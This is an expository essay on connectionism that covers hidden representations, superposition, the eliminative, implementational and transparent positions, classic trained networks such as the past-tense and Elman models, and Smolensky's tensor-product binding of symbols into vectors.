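# Transparent and eliminative connectionism: whether hand-designed networks make hidden representations readable as symbols

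## Symbols, hidden representations and the positions in dispute

Connectionism is a movement in cognitive science that tries to explain thinking with artificial neural networks, which are large collections of simple numerical units joined by connections of adjustable strength. The rival classical view holds that the mind works roughly as a digital computer does, by applying rules to symbols. A symbol in this sense is a discrete, reusable element that combines with others by rules sensitive to their arrangement. For example, "cats chase dogs" and "dogs chase cats" contain the same three symbols but differ in meaning because the symbols are in a different order.

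Connectionists have never agreed on what their networks mean for the classical view. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Connectionism* distinguishes radical connectionists, who want to drop symbols from the science of mind altogether, from implementational connectionists, who take networks to be the machinery on which a symbol system runs. A smaller group starts from the symbols, writes them into a network by an explicit code, and can therefore look up what each internal state stands for. Whether this gives an understanding that trained networks do not offer depends on what counts as reading a network, so some terms need defining first.

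### How a network computes and learns

Each unit in a network has an activation value, often between 0 and 1, and each connection has a weight, which may be positive or negative. One unit's influence on another is its activation times the weight of the connection between them. In an example from the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Connectionism*, an activation of 1 across a weight of 0.02 contributes 0.02. The receiving unit adds up its inputs and passes the total through an activation function. If that function is a sharp threshold at 0.65, a total of 0.7 switches the unit on and 0.2 leaves it off.

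Units usually come in layers. The input layer holds an encoding of the problem, the output layer holds the answer, and any layer in between is hidden. A hidden representation is the set of activation values on the hidden units.

Exclusive or, which is true when exactly one of two statements is true, shows why hidden units matter. Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert showed in 1969 that no choice of weights lets a network without a hidden layer compute it. Two hidden units are enough. Each receives both inputs with weights of 1, but one has a threshold of 0.5 and the other a threshold of 1.5. The low-threshold unit comes on when at least one input is on, and the high-threshold unit comes on only when both are. They connect to an output unit with weights of 1 and −1, respectively. The output unit has a threshold of 0.5, so it comes on only when exactly one input is on. This network is easy to read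 because its hidden units compute "or" and "and".

Here a person chose the weights, but in most networks a training procedure, usually backpropagation, finds them. The weights start at random values, the network receives an example, and the procedure compares the network's output with the desired output. For a connection into an output unit, the change in weight is a small learning rate times the error times the activation of the sending unit. Hidden units have no desired value, so the procedure calculates how much each one contributed to the total error and adjusts its incoming weights accordingly. Training may take hundreds of thousands of rounds.

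The training procedure doesn't fix what a hidden unit should stand for. Smolensky (1988) remarked in *On the proper treatment of connectionism* that nobody tells these units what their values should be, even during training. The hidden units of a trained exclusive-or network might end up standing for "or" and "and", but they might equally stand for "the first input but not the second" and "the second but not the first", which gives the same answers.

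### Local codes, distributed codes and superposition

In a local code, one unit stands for one thing. Touretzky (1987), in *Issues in Symbol Processing*, describes a locally coded model that interprets the sentence "The astronomer married the star". The unit for "astronomer" first makes the heavenly-body unit more active than the movie-star unit, and then "married" reverses this, much as a human reader changes their mind.

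Local codes are easy to read but poor at building complex representations from simpler ones. The philosopher Jerry Fodor and the cognitive scientist Zenon Pylyshyn objected that a designer can assign units to P, to Q and to "P and Q", yet nothing in the third unit shows that the conjunction contains P. A connection from "P and Q" to P lets the network infer P, but it doesn't let the network break the conjunction into its parts or build "P and Q and R" from parts it already has. Touretzky accepted this objection to local codes but denied that it applies to every distributed code.

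In a distributed representation, each item is a pattern over many units, and each unit takes part in representing many items. Training tends to produce such representations. NETtalk, a 1987 network that learned to pronounce English text, developed one characteristic pattern for vowels and another for consonants across all its hidden units, and no single unit stood for either.

The activations of a hidden layer with *n* units are *n* numbers, so they define a point, or vector, in a space of *n* dimensions. Researchers who study the insides of trained networks commonly assume that a feature is a direction in that space, and that the dot product of the layer's state with that direction measures how strongly the feature is present. To calculate it, one multiplies the matching entries and adds the results. If a feature has the direction (0.6, 0.8), the state (1.2, 1.6) gives a reading of 2. The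 same state gives 0 for a feature with the direction (0.8, −0.6), which is at right angles to the first. An observer would learn little from either unit alone. A local code is the special case in which every feature's direction lies along the axis of a single unit. The assumption that features are directions works well for many features, but it is not guaranteed to work for all of them.

A space of *n* dimensions has room for only *n* directions at right angles to one another. Superposition stores more features than that by letting their vectors overlap. For example, two hidden units can represent three features with directions of length 1 set 120 degrees apart, so that the dot product of any two directions is −0.5. Each feature is read by taking the dot product of the hidden state with its direction. If one feature is present, its reading is 1 and the others are −0.5, so a threshold a little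 above zero picks out the right one. If two are present, their readings are 0.5 and the absent one's is −1, so the same threshold works. If all three are present, the vectors cancel and every reading is 0, just as when no features are present. Superposition therefore loses little when few features occur together, but anyone reading the network has to account for interference between features. A designer can avoid this interference by keeping the directions at right angles, which requires at least one unit per feature.

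### What networks do to symbolic explanations

The names of the two main camps come from Pinker and Prince's *On Language and Connectionism* (1988), a long critique of a network that learned English past tenses. Pinker and Prince distinguished several ways such models could relate to theories that use rules and symbols.

According to implementational connectionism, individual networks perform elementary operations, such as matching an input against memory, and the connections between networks have exactly the same structure as the symbol manipulations in the rules. On this view, symbolic theories remain mostly intact and determine much of how the networks fit together.

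Eliminative connectionism holds that network models replace symbolic ones as explanations. If this is right, nobody could find a principled mapping from the parts of the network to the steps or memory structures of a symbolic theory, network states that match the intermediate states of the theory's program, or patterns of damage that match the loss of one of the program's components. The symbolic model might remain a useful heuristic, but it would be "only an analogy or a rough summary of regularities". Pinker and Prince noted how far this departs from ordinary computing, where the program and the circuit diagram both describe the machine exactly, at different levels.

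They also allowed for a revisionist position, on which theorists must still use symbols, but unfamiliar ones, because of the operations that networks make available.

Smolensky rejected both main positions. On his view, which he called limitivist, symbolic laws hold approximately, and a theorist can show why by deriving them from the network's laws as certain quantities approach a limit. He modelled this on physics, where Newtonian mechanics is not literally true of a quantum world, but quantum theory implies that it is nearly true within a certain range. For most phenomena in that range, Newtonian mechanics supplies the only available explanation. For cognition, Smolensky's limits include the number of units and the learning time both growing towards infinity, and the overlap between stored vectors shrinking to zero, which eliminates the interference from superposition. *The Emergent Symbolic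 Structure of Artificial Neural Networks* (2026) provides evidence that trained networks come close to symbol structures.

Limitivism and eliminativism are closer than their names suggest. By Pinker and Prince's wording, anyone who calls symbolic descriptions approximate is already close to eliminating them. Touretzky, who had built networks that carry out symbol processing, described Smolensky's paper as a sort of "Eliminativist Manifesto", while another commentator, Hanson, called it strongly implementational. Smolensky replied that his critics had committed an "Extremist Fallacy" by assuming that anyone who rejects one extreme must hold the other or be incoherent. An eliminativist sees no systematic relation between the network and the symbolic account, while Smolensky's approximation is supposed to follow from how the network works. This seems a real difference, but the limitivist has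 to produce the derivation, because an eliminativist would also predict a symbolic summary that fits fairly well for reasons nobody can give.

These labels have remained in use since the 1980s. *Large Language Models are not Models of Natural Language* (2021) classes deep learning networks as eliminative, on the grounds that when such a network goes from a state representing "P and Q" to one representing P, the operation does not work by virtue of the formula's parts. Fodor and Pylyshyn made the related complaint that connectionists had not explained systematicity, the way the ability to understand some sentences is bound up with the ability to understand others. Connectionist models now underlie the large language models in everyday use, and *Fodor and Pylyshyn's Systematicity Challenge Still Stands* (2026) holds that the challenge has still not been met.

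### Transparent connectionism

The name "transparent connectionism" is much newer than the others. Carmantini, beim Graben and colleagues (2016) proposed it in *A modular architecture for transparent computation in Recurrent Neural Networks* for a line of work that was already more than 25 years old. They also added their own construction, which turns automata into networks without training. Few others have adopted the name.

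Transparent connectionists object that grouping a trained network's hidden states by similarity may show that nouns sit near nouns, but it does not show how the symbols in the training data relate to one another structurally. They therefore begin with the symbol structure, split it into fillers (the elements) and roles (the positions they occupy), and convert the result into vectors with a stated formula. Because the formula is known, they can resolve the representation at every step of the encoding.

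The guarantee covers only the encoding. In the older work that Carmantini and colleagues describe, the encoded vectors are then used to train another network, whose hidden units may be as hard to interpret as any others. Their own construction avoids this problem because the designer programs the weights directly.

Transparent connectionism is a way of building networks, while eliminative connectionism is a thesis about which explanations science should keep. Carmantini and colleagues contrast the two, which makes them look like rivals, but a person could accept both by building decodable networks for engineering purposes while holding that brains contain nothing of the kind. Smolensky comes close to being a real example of this independence, since his vector codes are central to the transparent tradition, yet he rejected the view that networks merely implement symbol systems. Later usage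 blurs the distinction further. *A Short Survey of Systematic Generalization* (Li, 2022) describes eliminative connectionism partly as designing networks without knowledge of a symbol system, which turns the thesis into a building method.

The philosopher Andy Clark had earlier called classical symbolic systems "semantically transparent" and described connectionism as deliberately avoiding such transparency, so "transparent connectionism" would have sounded contradictory to him. But Clark was concerned with whether the items inside a system match the concepts people use to describe what it does, while Carmantini and colleagues ask only that someone can decode the vectors. The decoded result might be a label such as "state 3", which means nothing outside the machine.

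### Decoding, explanation and minds

Arguments about connectionism shift between three questions: whether someone can decode the network's states, whether symbols explain what the network does, and whether minds use symbols. Answering yes to any one of these does not settle the others.

Decoding is the most practical of the three. The UK AI Security Institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that several properties that let people oversee AI systems are weakening. As one measure, a Chinese news report, 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), says that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, without writing out any working, solved problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes. For the best model tested before it, the equivalent was problems that would take the student about 6 minutes. A model does its unwritten working in its hidden states, so people who want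 to check that working need a way to read those states.

However, decoding a hidden unit's state is not enough to explain what the network does. If the exclusive-or network had a third hidden unit that copied the first input but had no connection to the output, we could decode that unit's state perfectly, but it would not help explain the network's answer.

A rule can also explain a system that has no stored rule to decode. Touretzky's example is a thermostat, which turns on the furnace when the temperature falls below the setting. The thermostat contains no interpreter that looks up this rule, but the rule accurately summarises what causes what, and Touretzky held that this is all a symbolic-level theory requires. A single-unit network can learn to do the same thing.

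A network that runs a grammar shows that neuron-like parts could run one. Finding out whether human minds do so requires evidence about people, such as the mistakes children make with verbs. The same caution applies to eliminativists. Touretzky thought that the networks of his day had succeeded at tasks simple enough to need only pattern matching. Such success shows that those tasks do not require symbols, but it does not settle whether harder tasks do.

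### Four tests for a symbolic reading

A symbolic reading of a network explicitly maps hidden states to symbol structures and claims that the network's steps follow operations on those structures. Pinker and Prince list what eliminativists expect nobody to find. A symbolic reading must show these same things, so the list provides four tests, which apply equally to hand-set and trained networks.

1. Is the encoding map explicit? Somebody should be able to write down which state stands for which structure, including for states they have not yet observed. A plot in which similar words sit close together falls short of this.
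2. Do the network's steps match the symbolic steps? A program and a network can agree on every answer and reach it by different routes, as the two solutions to exclusive or do. The intermediate states have to correspond as well.
3. Do edits to hidden states have the predicted effect? Researchers call such an edit a causal intervention. In the hand-set exclusive-or network, turn on both inputs and force the "and" unit to 0. The reading predicts that the output will come on, and it does. Forcing the idle copying unit to any value changes nothing, which exposes it as a bystander.
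4. Does the reading extend to new combinations? Li's example is a model that has seen blue rectangles and green triangles in training and must then deal with a blue triangle. Symbols are reusable by definition, so a reading that holds only for combinations the network has already met has not yet found any. Exclusive or is no help with this test, since it has only four possible inputs and a lookup table would do as well.

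## Trained networks offered as replacements for symbols

The eliminative view drew most of its support from a handful of trained networks that seemed to do jobs linguists had thought needed symbols. Critics examined these networks in unusual detail. Of the two most influential, one put English verbs into the past tense and the other predicted the next word of a sentence. Philosophers used a third, much smaller network to argue that beliefs might not exist.

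### The past-tense model

English-speaking children tend to say "came" at first, then "comed" or "camed", and eventually "came" again. During the middle period they also turn an invented verb such as "rick" into "ricked". Linguists took this as fairly strong evidence that the child has acquired a rule and is overusing it.

In 1986 Rumelhart and McClelland, in *On Learning the Past Tenses of English Verbs*, reproduced this sequence with a network that contains no statement of the rule. They compared rule-like behavior to a honeycomb, whose regular pattern fits a rule even though it comes from balls of wax pressing against each other and the wax contains no copy of the rule. They were more cautious than some of their followers. They accepted that rules describe people's speech fairly closely, and denied only that speakers must have those rules explicitly represented in their minds.

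A network of fixed size needs a way to represent words of different lengths. Rumelhart and McClelland split each word into overlapping triples of sounds, so that "came" becomes start-k-ay, k-ay-m and ay-m-end. Giving every triple its own unit would take more than 42,000 units, so each unit instead stands for a triple of sound features, such as a vowel between two consonants that block the airflow through the mouth. Each triple of sounds turns on 16 units, plus a fixed selection of similar ones to encourage generalisation. The network has 460 input units for the stem and 460 output units for the past tense, with every input connected directly to every output.

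The more an output unit's total input exceeds its threshold, the more likely the unit is to come on. If a unit stays off when it should be on, training adds 1 to every weight from an active input and subtracts 1 from the threshold. If it comes on when it should be off, training does the reverse.

A toy version with eight inputs and eight outputs shows how one set of weights can hold both a rule and an exception. Each input pattern turns on one unit from 1 to 3, one from 4 to 6, and either 7 or 8. The rule is to copy the first two and swap 7 with 8, so 2-4-7 becomes 2-4-8. The only exception is 1-4-7, which stays the same. Rumelhart and McClelland first trained the network on the exception and one regular pattern, and it got each output unit right nearly 90% of the time. They then trained it on all 18 patterns. After ten rounds, it treated 1-4-7 as regular. With more training, the weights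 from units 1 and 4 to output 7 became strongly positive and those to output 8 strongly negative, and after 500 rounds the network got the exception right nearly every time. Units 1 and 4 also take part in regular patterns, so none of these weights is used only for the exception.

The full simulation worked the same way on 506 verbs. Rumelhart and McClelland first trained the network for ten rounds on ten very common verbs, eight of them irregular. They then added 410 more, mostly regular, and ran another 190 rounds, keeping the other 86 verbs for testing. On its first exposure to the new verbs, the network already got 65–75% of the output features right, against 50% by chance. For about the next twenty rounds, though, for the common irregular verbs, answers like "comed" and "camed" were together stronger than the correct answer. The correct answers then became stronger, and by the end the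 network made almost no errors on the 420 verbs.

Like preschoolers, the network tended to leave a verb unchanged if it already ended in *t* or *d*. Preschoolers regularise verbs like "blow" most often and verbs like "catch" least often. The network's ranking was similar, although it regularised verbs like "break" more than children do.

The dip in performance is due in large part to the training schedule. The verbs were 80% irregular for the first ten rounds and 80% regular after that, and the errors began exactly at the switch. Rumelhart and McClelland admitted that this change was more abrupt than anything a child experiences, but pointed out that children's vocabularies grow explosively at some stage. Their measure of errors was also somewhat generous, because it compared the strengths of a few candidate answers they had supplied, such as "gave", "give", "gived" and "gaved".

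The model is an odd example to use in an argument about hidden representations, because it has no hidden layer. Its designers assigned a meaning to every unit, so anyone can decode its states. Its 211,600 weights are hard to interpret, because no single weight corresponds to "add -ed" or to "come becomes came".

### The argument over regular verbs

Pinker and Prince, whose long critique named the eliminative and implementational camps, thought the network was the wrong tool for regular verbs. They summarised their case in *Pinker & Prince Reply (short version)* (1988), a message to an email digest, and expanded on it in a longer letter. A network of this type learns correlations between the sounds of the stem and the sounds of the past tense. Such correlations exist among irregular verbs, which come in families like "sing" and "ring", and Pinker and Prince thought psychologists had learned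 something from the model there. But the regular ending attaches to a verb whatever it sounds like. Speakers say "braked" even though "brake" sounds exactly like "break". A network that receives only sounds gets the same input for both verbs, so it has no basis for treating them differently.

*Rethinking Eliminative Connectionism* (Marcus, 1998) describes simulations by Prasada and Pinker in which the past-tense network tended to give unfamiliar verbs past tenses such as "imin" for "smeeb" and "freezled" for "frilg". People asked to inflect odd-sounding verbs just add the regular past-tense ending.

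Egedi and Sproat had already tried a network with a hidden layer, backpropagation, and different ways of encoding sounds and reading the output. According to Pinker and Prince, its successes and failures were almost identical to the original model's, which counted against the obvious defence that the original was primitive. In the same exchange, the cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad replied that two attempts were not many, and that a learner which sampled enough verbs should be able to discover a default ending that works for most of them.

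Harnad seems to have been right about what networks can learn, though progress was not steady. In 1994, *Learning the Past Tense of English Verbs* reported that a symbolic learner, which builds decision trees, beat networks by a wide margin on verbs that were not in the training data. A better network later beat the symbolic learner, so the first result probably reflected weak networks. In 2018 Christo Kirov and Ryan Cotterell tried an encoder–decoder, a recurrent network that takes in the stem and produces the past tense one sound at a time. It overcame most of the failures Pinker and Prince listed. A year later Maria Corkery, Yevgen Matusevych and Sharon Goldwater trained the same kind of network many times. They found that its agreement with people's judgements of invented verbs varied from run to run, and was worse overall than that of an older rule-based model.

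Networks can learn the regular past tense, but this does not show that they learn it as people do. Pinker and Prince had said from the start that they cared about this second question. Researchers also dispute how cleanly regular and irregular verbs divide. Seidenberg and Plaut (2012), reviewing the debate from the network side, call the system "quasiregular", meaning that irregular forms depart from the main pattern to different degrees. "Kept" still ends in the regular *t* sound, while "went" shares nothing with "go". If a rule and a memory store were separate, the resemblance between "kept" and regular forms would have to be a coincidence or a product of the language's history.

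Pinker and Prince wrote in the letters that if someone wires up a network by hand, consulting a rule at every decision, then the rule explains why the network is wired that way, and in the most interesting sense the network "is" a rule. A designer who wants a readable network may be happy with this, but it means that such a network cannot be evidence against symbols.

### Predicting the next word

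Elman (1990) gave his network a simple form of memory. After each word, the network copies its hidden state into context units, which feed back into the hidden layer along with the next word. The hidden state therefore depends on both the current word and the words before it.

Elman wrote a program that filled templates such as "human, eating verb, food" with words from a vocabulary of 29, generating 10,000 sentences of two or three words each. He joined them into a stream of 27,354 words with no gaps between sentences. Each word switched on a different one of the 31 input units, so the input code made "cat" no more similar to "dog" than to "smash". The network had 150 hidden units and 150 context units, and was trained to predict the next word in six passes through the stream.

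The exact word was unpredictable because the program chose at random, so Elman compared the outputs with the actual frequencies of each possible continuation. On the training sentences themselves, the average cosine between the two was 0.916, where 1 would be a perfect match in proportions.

Elman then froze the weights, ran the stream through once more and recorded the hidden states. He averaged the hidden states for each of the 29 words into one vector and applied hierarchical clustering, which repeatedly joins the two closest vectors or groups until everything belongs to one tree. The tree split into verbs and nouns. The verbs divided according to whether they take an object, and the nouns into animate and inanimate, with further branches for humans, animals, food and breakable things. Since the input code contained none of this information, the categories had to come from the order of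 the words.

But it's less clear that the categories came from learning. Tony Plate warned Elman that averaging could produce such a tree by itself. Hidden states depend heavily on the preceding words, and words of the same category have similar predecessors, so their average hidden states will be similar even in an untrained network. Elman responded by clustering all the individual hidden states, and found that no occurrence of any word landed in another word's branch. This is reassuring about the individual words, but a direct test of the larger categories would compare the tree with one from an untrained network.

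The same worry applies to Elman's test with a new word, "zog". He replaced "man" with "zog" throughout a fresh set of sentences and ran them through the network without further training. "Zog" took the place of "man" in the tree, and Elman compared this with how people guess a new word's meaning from context. However, "zog" appeared in exactly the contexts where "man" would have appeared, so averaging would tend to put it there anyway.

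### What clusters and components leave out

Carmantini and colleagues object that a tree that puts "cats" near "dogs" doesn't show how a network distinguishes "cats chase dogs" from "dogs chase cats".

The complaint is mostly fair to Elman, though he did look for something more. When he examined individual occurrences of "boy", those at the start of a sentence mostly clustered together, as did those at the end. Occurrences of "girl" divided the same way. Elman concluded that the network distinguishes word types from their particular occurrences without the indexing or binding that symbolic systems use. He also concluded that two occurrences of "John" are related in the same way as the matching occurrences of "Mary". This would be a structural relation, because moving from subject to object would shift the hidden state in the same direction whatever the noun. But a clustering tree shows only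 how far apart states are, so it can't confirm that the directions match. Also, in sentences of two or three words, being last is nearly the same as being the object, so the clusters may reflect word position rather than grammatical role.

Marcus doubts that the clusters are grammatical categories. Someone who reads "the gerenuk eluded the lion" knows that "the lion chased the gerenuk" is also grammatical. But in Elman's kind of network, a noun that has appeared in only one sentence produces a very different hidden state from a noun that has appeared in many. Marcus concludes that the clusters reflect shared contexts, which happened to coincide with grammatical categories because Elman's program used all the words of a category in the same ways. Tight clusters can also lose information about individual words. If "cats" and "dogs" produced identical hidden states, the network could still predict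 the right verb ending, but its hidden state would no longer show which animal the sentence was about.

Elman suggested principal component analysis for following the network's path through a sentence, since clustering loses the order of the states. The method finds the direction along which the hidden states vary most, then the direction at right angles to it with the most remaining variation, and so on. A researcher can then plot the 150-dimensional states on two or three axes. But large variation doesn't imply importance. The idle copying unit in the exclusive-or example would vary as much as any other unit and contribute nothing to the answer.

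Neither method involves a causal intervention. Good performance also doesn't show that internal steps match. In later experiments, networks of Elman's design learned to recognise strings from a small finite-state grammar, a system that moves between a fixed set of states as it reads each symbol. When a network had barely enough hidden units, its hidden patterns came to correspond to the grammar's states, but a network could recognise the strings perfectly without this correspondence.

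### Copying even and odd numbers

Marcus wanted a test that would distinguish networks from symbol systems by their behaviour, so he chose one of the simplest possible rules, that the output should equal the input. He trained a network with ten inputs, ten hidden units and ten outputs to copy ten-digit binary numbers. When he used all 1,024 numbers, it learned the task easily. He then trained it only on even numbers, which end in 0. Given an odd number such as 1111111111, it produced 1111111110.

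The network's answer is consistent with its training examples, in which the last digit of the output was always 0. People nonetheless expect the output to be the same as the input. Marcus's evidence about people on this task was informal, but he also cites experiments in which people applied patterns to new material and networks did not.

Changing the learning rate, the order of examples or the number of hidden units or layers made no difference because of how backpropagation works. At every layer, it changes a weight in proportion to the activation of the sending unit. When the network is trained on even numbers, the last input unit always has activation 0, so its outgoing weights never change from their random starting values. The last output unit always has a target of 0, so it learns to stay off. Its error depends only on its own target and activation, so nothing the network learns about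 copying the other nine digits carries over to the tenth. Marcus describes such a network as a set of separate classifiers that happen to share hidden units.

Elman's design has the same limitation. Marcus trained a version of it on sentences like "a rose is a rose" and "a tulip is a tulip", then gave it "a blicket is a". It did not predict "blicket". Training it on 999 such words would not help with the thousandth. It also doesn't help if the unit is familiar from another task. Marcus taught his network to copy all the numbers, both odd and even, then trained it to reverse the digits of even numbers. It still failed to reverse odd ones.

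Distributed codes for words, which a defender might propose, would make a new word just a new mixture of familiar features. This works if every feature has appeared in training, which nobody can guarantee. Distributed codes can also be ambiguous when a network has to give two answers at once. Suppose Arthur's code turns on units 1 and 2, Victoria's 3 and 4, Penny's 1 and 3, and Mike's 2 and 4. The output for Arthur and Victoria is then the same as the output for Penny and Mike, with all four units on.

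A network with one input unit, one output unit and a weight of 1 between them can copy any number, either by taking the digits one at a time or by representing the whole number as one activation value. Marcus counts both designs as implementations of symbol manipulation because they have the same intermediate states as a program that copies the contents of a variable. He is right by the tests for a symbolic reading. But this puts the eliminativist in an awkward position, since any network that passes the copying test is likely to look like an implementation of copying. Implementing a symbolic operation is also not much of an achievement if a single connection with a weight of 1 counts.

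Marcus's argument holds for networks in which each connection learns separately, and he did not extend it to all networks. It does not apply to networks that reuse the same weights for every position.

### Beliefs without a place of their own

The past-tense dispute was about rules, whereas *Connectionism, Eliminativism and the Future of Folk Psychology* (Ramsey, Stich and Garon, 1990) is about beliefs. Ramsey, Stich and Garon argued that common sense treats beliefs as separate states that a person can gain or lose one at a time, and that can each be active on one occasion and idle on another. Suppose Inspector Clouseau believes that the village hotel is closed and that the morning train no longer runs. The butler claims to have stayed at the hotel and returned on that train, and Clouseau infers that he is lying. Common sense assumes there is a fact about whether Clouseau drew this inference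 from one belief, the other, or both.

Ramsey and colleagues trained a network, Network A, with 16 inputs, four hidden units and one output to judge 16 statements, such as "Dogs have fur" (true) and "Fish have fleas" (false). Eight inputs coded the animal and eight coded the feature. Network A also gave the right answers for "Cats have legs" and "Cats have scales", which were not in its training set. They then trained Network B on the same statements plus "Fish have eggs". The two networks differed in many weights throughout, and no part of Network B stood for the new statement, whereas a symbolic memory would have stored it as a separate item. Ramsey and colleagues concluded that it makes no sense to ask whether a particular stored belief caused a particular answer.

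Ramsey and colleagues argued that if human memory works like this, then beliefs as common sense describes them do not exist. They took no position on whether it does, but they still had to answer people who thought the network contained such beliefs. One suggestion was that the belief that dogs have fur is the pattern on the hidden units when the network receives that statement. They answered that beliefs last for years, while the network has only one such pattern at a time. Another was that the belief is the network's standing disposition to produce the pattern. They replied that dispositions do last, but that in such a network all of them depend on the same weights, so one can't be active while another is idle.

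They conceded more to the suggestion that the network has a discrete code nobody has noticed. They could not rule this out, and agreed that finding one would seriously undermine their argument, but they thought it was up to critics to show that it was likely.

The codes that Ramsey and colleagues chose allow a shortcut. The features that belong to fish (scales, fins and gills) each turn on two input units, while those that belong to dogs or cats (fur, paws, legs and fleas) turn on four or more. A network could classify all 16 statements correctly by treating a statement as true if the animal is a fish and the feature has a short code, or if neither holds. This rule also works for "Fish have eggs", since the code for eggs turns on three units. Two hidden units would be enough to compute it, as with exclusive or. Network A's answers alone can't show whether it uses this rule, but editing its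 hidden states could. If it does, it has no separate beliefs because the rule makes storing them unnecessary. Ramsey and colleagues would be right that no part of the network holds the belief that dogs have fur, but the network would still be perfectly readable.

The philosopher Andy Clark had rejected this style of argument a year earlier, in *Beyond Eliminativism* (1989), arguing that a good higher-level description can group together mechanisms that differ physically. Ramsey and colleagues regarded the many possible networks that store "dogs have fur" as a chaotic collection with nothing in common that connectionist theory could describe. On Clark's view, these networks can still belong together for the purposes of psychology, provided the grouping is interesting and useful. He also suggested that people may use both distributed patterns and symbols they create to stand for sets of those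 patterns, in which case some beliefs would be discrete.

Clark's first point blocks the step from "no separate part" to "no beliefs". But we can't use it to determine which belief moved Clouseau, because grouping many systems together doesn't identify the causes inside any one of them. Clark has to say that common sense can do without an answer, and he holds that eliminativists are wrong to demand discrete inner states. People who think there must be an answer will find Ramsey and colleagues more persuasive.

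### Bands in the hidden units

Five years later, István Berkeley and four colleagues found evidence that training can produce discrete codes. They studied a network that had learned to judge whether simple arguments were valid. The problems came from an early edition of Bechtel and Abrahamsen's textbook *Connectionism and the Mind*, whose second edition (2002) still treats logical inference as a kind of pattern recognition. Berkeley's group plotted each hidden unit's activation for the various inputs. The values bunched into bands instead of spreading out evenly, and the inputs in a band had recognisable properties in common.

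Berkeley later wrote in *Connectionism Reconsidered* that the network had become sensitive to an argument's main connective, such as "if… then" or "or". It had also developed "rules" that were in many instances close to those of natural deduction, the system that logic students learn. One such rule derives Q from "if P then Q" and P. Nobody had given the network these rules. Berkeley thought they might be the only way to do the task, which would explain why the network arrived at them.

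This goes further than a cluster tree, because a band describes a particular unit and someone can check that description on a new input. It also weakens the assumption Ramsey and colleagues relied on, that trained hidden units have no symbolic interpretation. But the task was logic, so the designers knew in advance that the main connective would matter and what to look for. A band also shows only that a unit sorts the inputs in a certain way. To find out whether the output depends on that sorting, someone has to edit the unit. Berkeley himself described the problem of working out what hidden units respond to as controversial and unsolved.

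## Tensor products: symbol structures built into vectors

Anyone who can say in English that John loves the girl can also say that the girl loves John. Fodor and Pylyshyn called facts like this the systematicity of language and used them to argue against connectionism in *Connectionism and Cognitive Architecture* (1988). Smolensky responded with a formula that encodes a sentence as a vector from which a reader can recover both the words and their positions. Philosophers still disagree about whether this formula answers the argument.

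### The systematicity argument

Fodor and Pylyshyn compared native speakers with someone who has memorised a phrase book. The memoriser might know how to say that Granny's cat is on Uncle Arthur's mat but not how to say that Uncle Arthur's cat is on Granny's mat, because each entry in a phrase book is independent of the others. Native speakers don't have gaps like this. The traditional explanation is that sentences consist of reusable parts. If a speaker knows that "John" and "the girl" are noun phrases, and that a noun phrase followed by "loves" and another noun phrase makes a sentence, they can form both "John loves the girl" and "The girl loves John".

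They applied the same reasoning to thought. Anyone who can think that John loves the girl can also think that the girl loves John, so the two thoughts must also consist of the same parts in different arrangements. They were prepared to bet that this holds for animals too. An animal that can learn to choose a picture in which a square is larger than a triangle should also be able to learn to choose one in which the triangle is larger.

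Older arguments for mental symbols assumed that people could in principle understand infinitely many sentences, and connectionists tended to reject that assumption. Systematicity was harder to dismiss because it appears in four-word sentences. Some critics have denied that thought is systematic. Fodor and Pylyshyn's defenders dispute this, most directly in *Systematicity redux* (2009).

The argument leaves connectionists with a dilemma. If a network has no structured representations, it can't explain systematicity. If it has them, it is just one way of building a symbol system, and psychologists can study the symbols without caring what they run on. Fodor and Pylyshyn argued that connectionists can't escape by having one unit for "John as the one who loves" and another for "John as the one who receives love". These units would be no more related to each other than to a unit for "has a handle",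 so a network could have one without the other.

Chalmers (1993), in *Connectionism and compositionality*, pointed out that Fodor and Pylyshyn's argument proves too much. They first consider a network with one unit per concept, then assert that nothing changes if patterns over many units replace the single units. If that were right, no network could represent structure, but Fodor and Pylyshyn accept that a network implementing an ordinary computer can. Chalmers traced the mistake to the assumption that each concept has a fixed place in the network. The argument fails if the pattern for "John" can vary with John's position in the sentence, but this leaves open how the pattern should vary.

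### Multiplying words by positions

*Tensor Product Variable Binding and the Representation of Symbolic Structures* (Smolensky, 1990) gave a general method for representing symbol structures as vectors. The designer first describes the structure as a set of fillers, each paired with a role. For "cats chase dogs", with the verb left out to keep the example small, the pairs are cats with subject and dogs with object.

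The designer then chooses a vector for each filler and each role. In this example, cats is (1, 0), dogs is (0, 1), subject is (1, 0) and object is (1, 1). The tensor product binds a filler to a role by multiplying every entry of one by every entry of the other. The results form a grid with a row for each entry of the filler and a column for each entry of the role. Each number in the grid is the activation of one unit in the network, so this example needs four units. The designer adds the grids to represent the whole sentence. In the table below, each inner bracket is a row of the grid.

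| | cats chase dogs | dogs chase cats |
|---|---|---|
| Subject binding | [[1, 0], [0, 0]] | [[0, 0], [1, 0]] |
| Object binding | [[0, 0], [1, 1]] | [[1, 1], [0, 0]] |
| Sum of the bindings | [[1, 0], [1, 1]] | [[1, 1], [1, 0]] |
| Sum of the word vectors alone | (1, 1) | (1, 1) |

Adding the word vectors gives the same result for both sentences. Adding the role vectors as well wouldn't help, because both sentences contain the same two roles. Only the multiplication records which word goes with which role.

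Reading a word back out is called unbinding. Each role has an unbinding vector, whose dot product with that role is 1 and with every other role is 0. The subject's is (1, −1), and the object's is (0, 1). For "cats chase dogs", the dot products of the rows of [[1, 0], [1, 1]] with (1, −1) are 1 and 0, which is the vector for cats. Their dot products with (0, 1) are 0 and 1, which is the vector for dogs. These two unbinding vectors work for every sentence in this code, including sentences about animals that the designer hasn't added yet. The reading therefore has an explicit encoding map and extends to new combinations by construction.

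Smolensky also showed that many earlier networks had used tensor products without the name. NETtalk's input had one unit for each letter in each position, which is a tensor product whose filler and role vectors are all local codes. In the past-tense model, a sound's role was defined by its two neighbours. This choice of roles is flawed because it gives a string of three identical sounds the same code as a string of four.

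The units in the local version look just like the ones for "John as the one who loves" that Fodor and Pylyshyn dismissed. However, a tensor product network produces these units by applying the same multiplication to every filler and role, so if it can bind John to one role, it can also bind him to the other.

### Roles that overlap

Unbinding is exact if the role vectors are linearly independent, meaning that none of them is a weighted sum of the others. If the designer adds a verb role with the vector (0, 1), the object vector (1, 1) becomes the sum of the subject and verb vectors. The grid for "fish" as an object is then the same as the grid for the sentence "fish fish", in which "fish" is both subject and verb, so no procedure can tell the two apart. Linear independence requires at least as many role units as there are roles.

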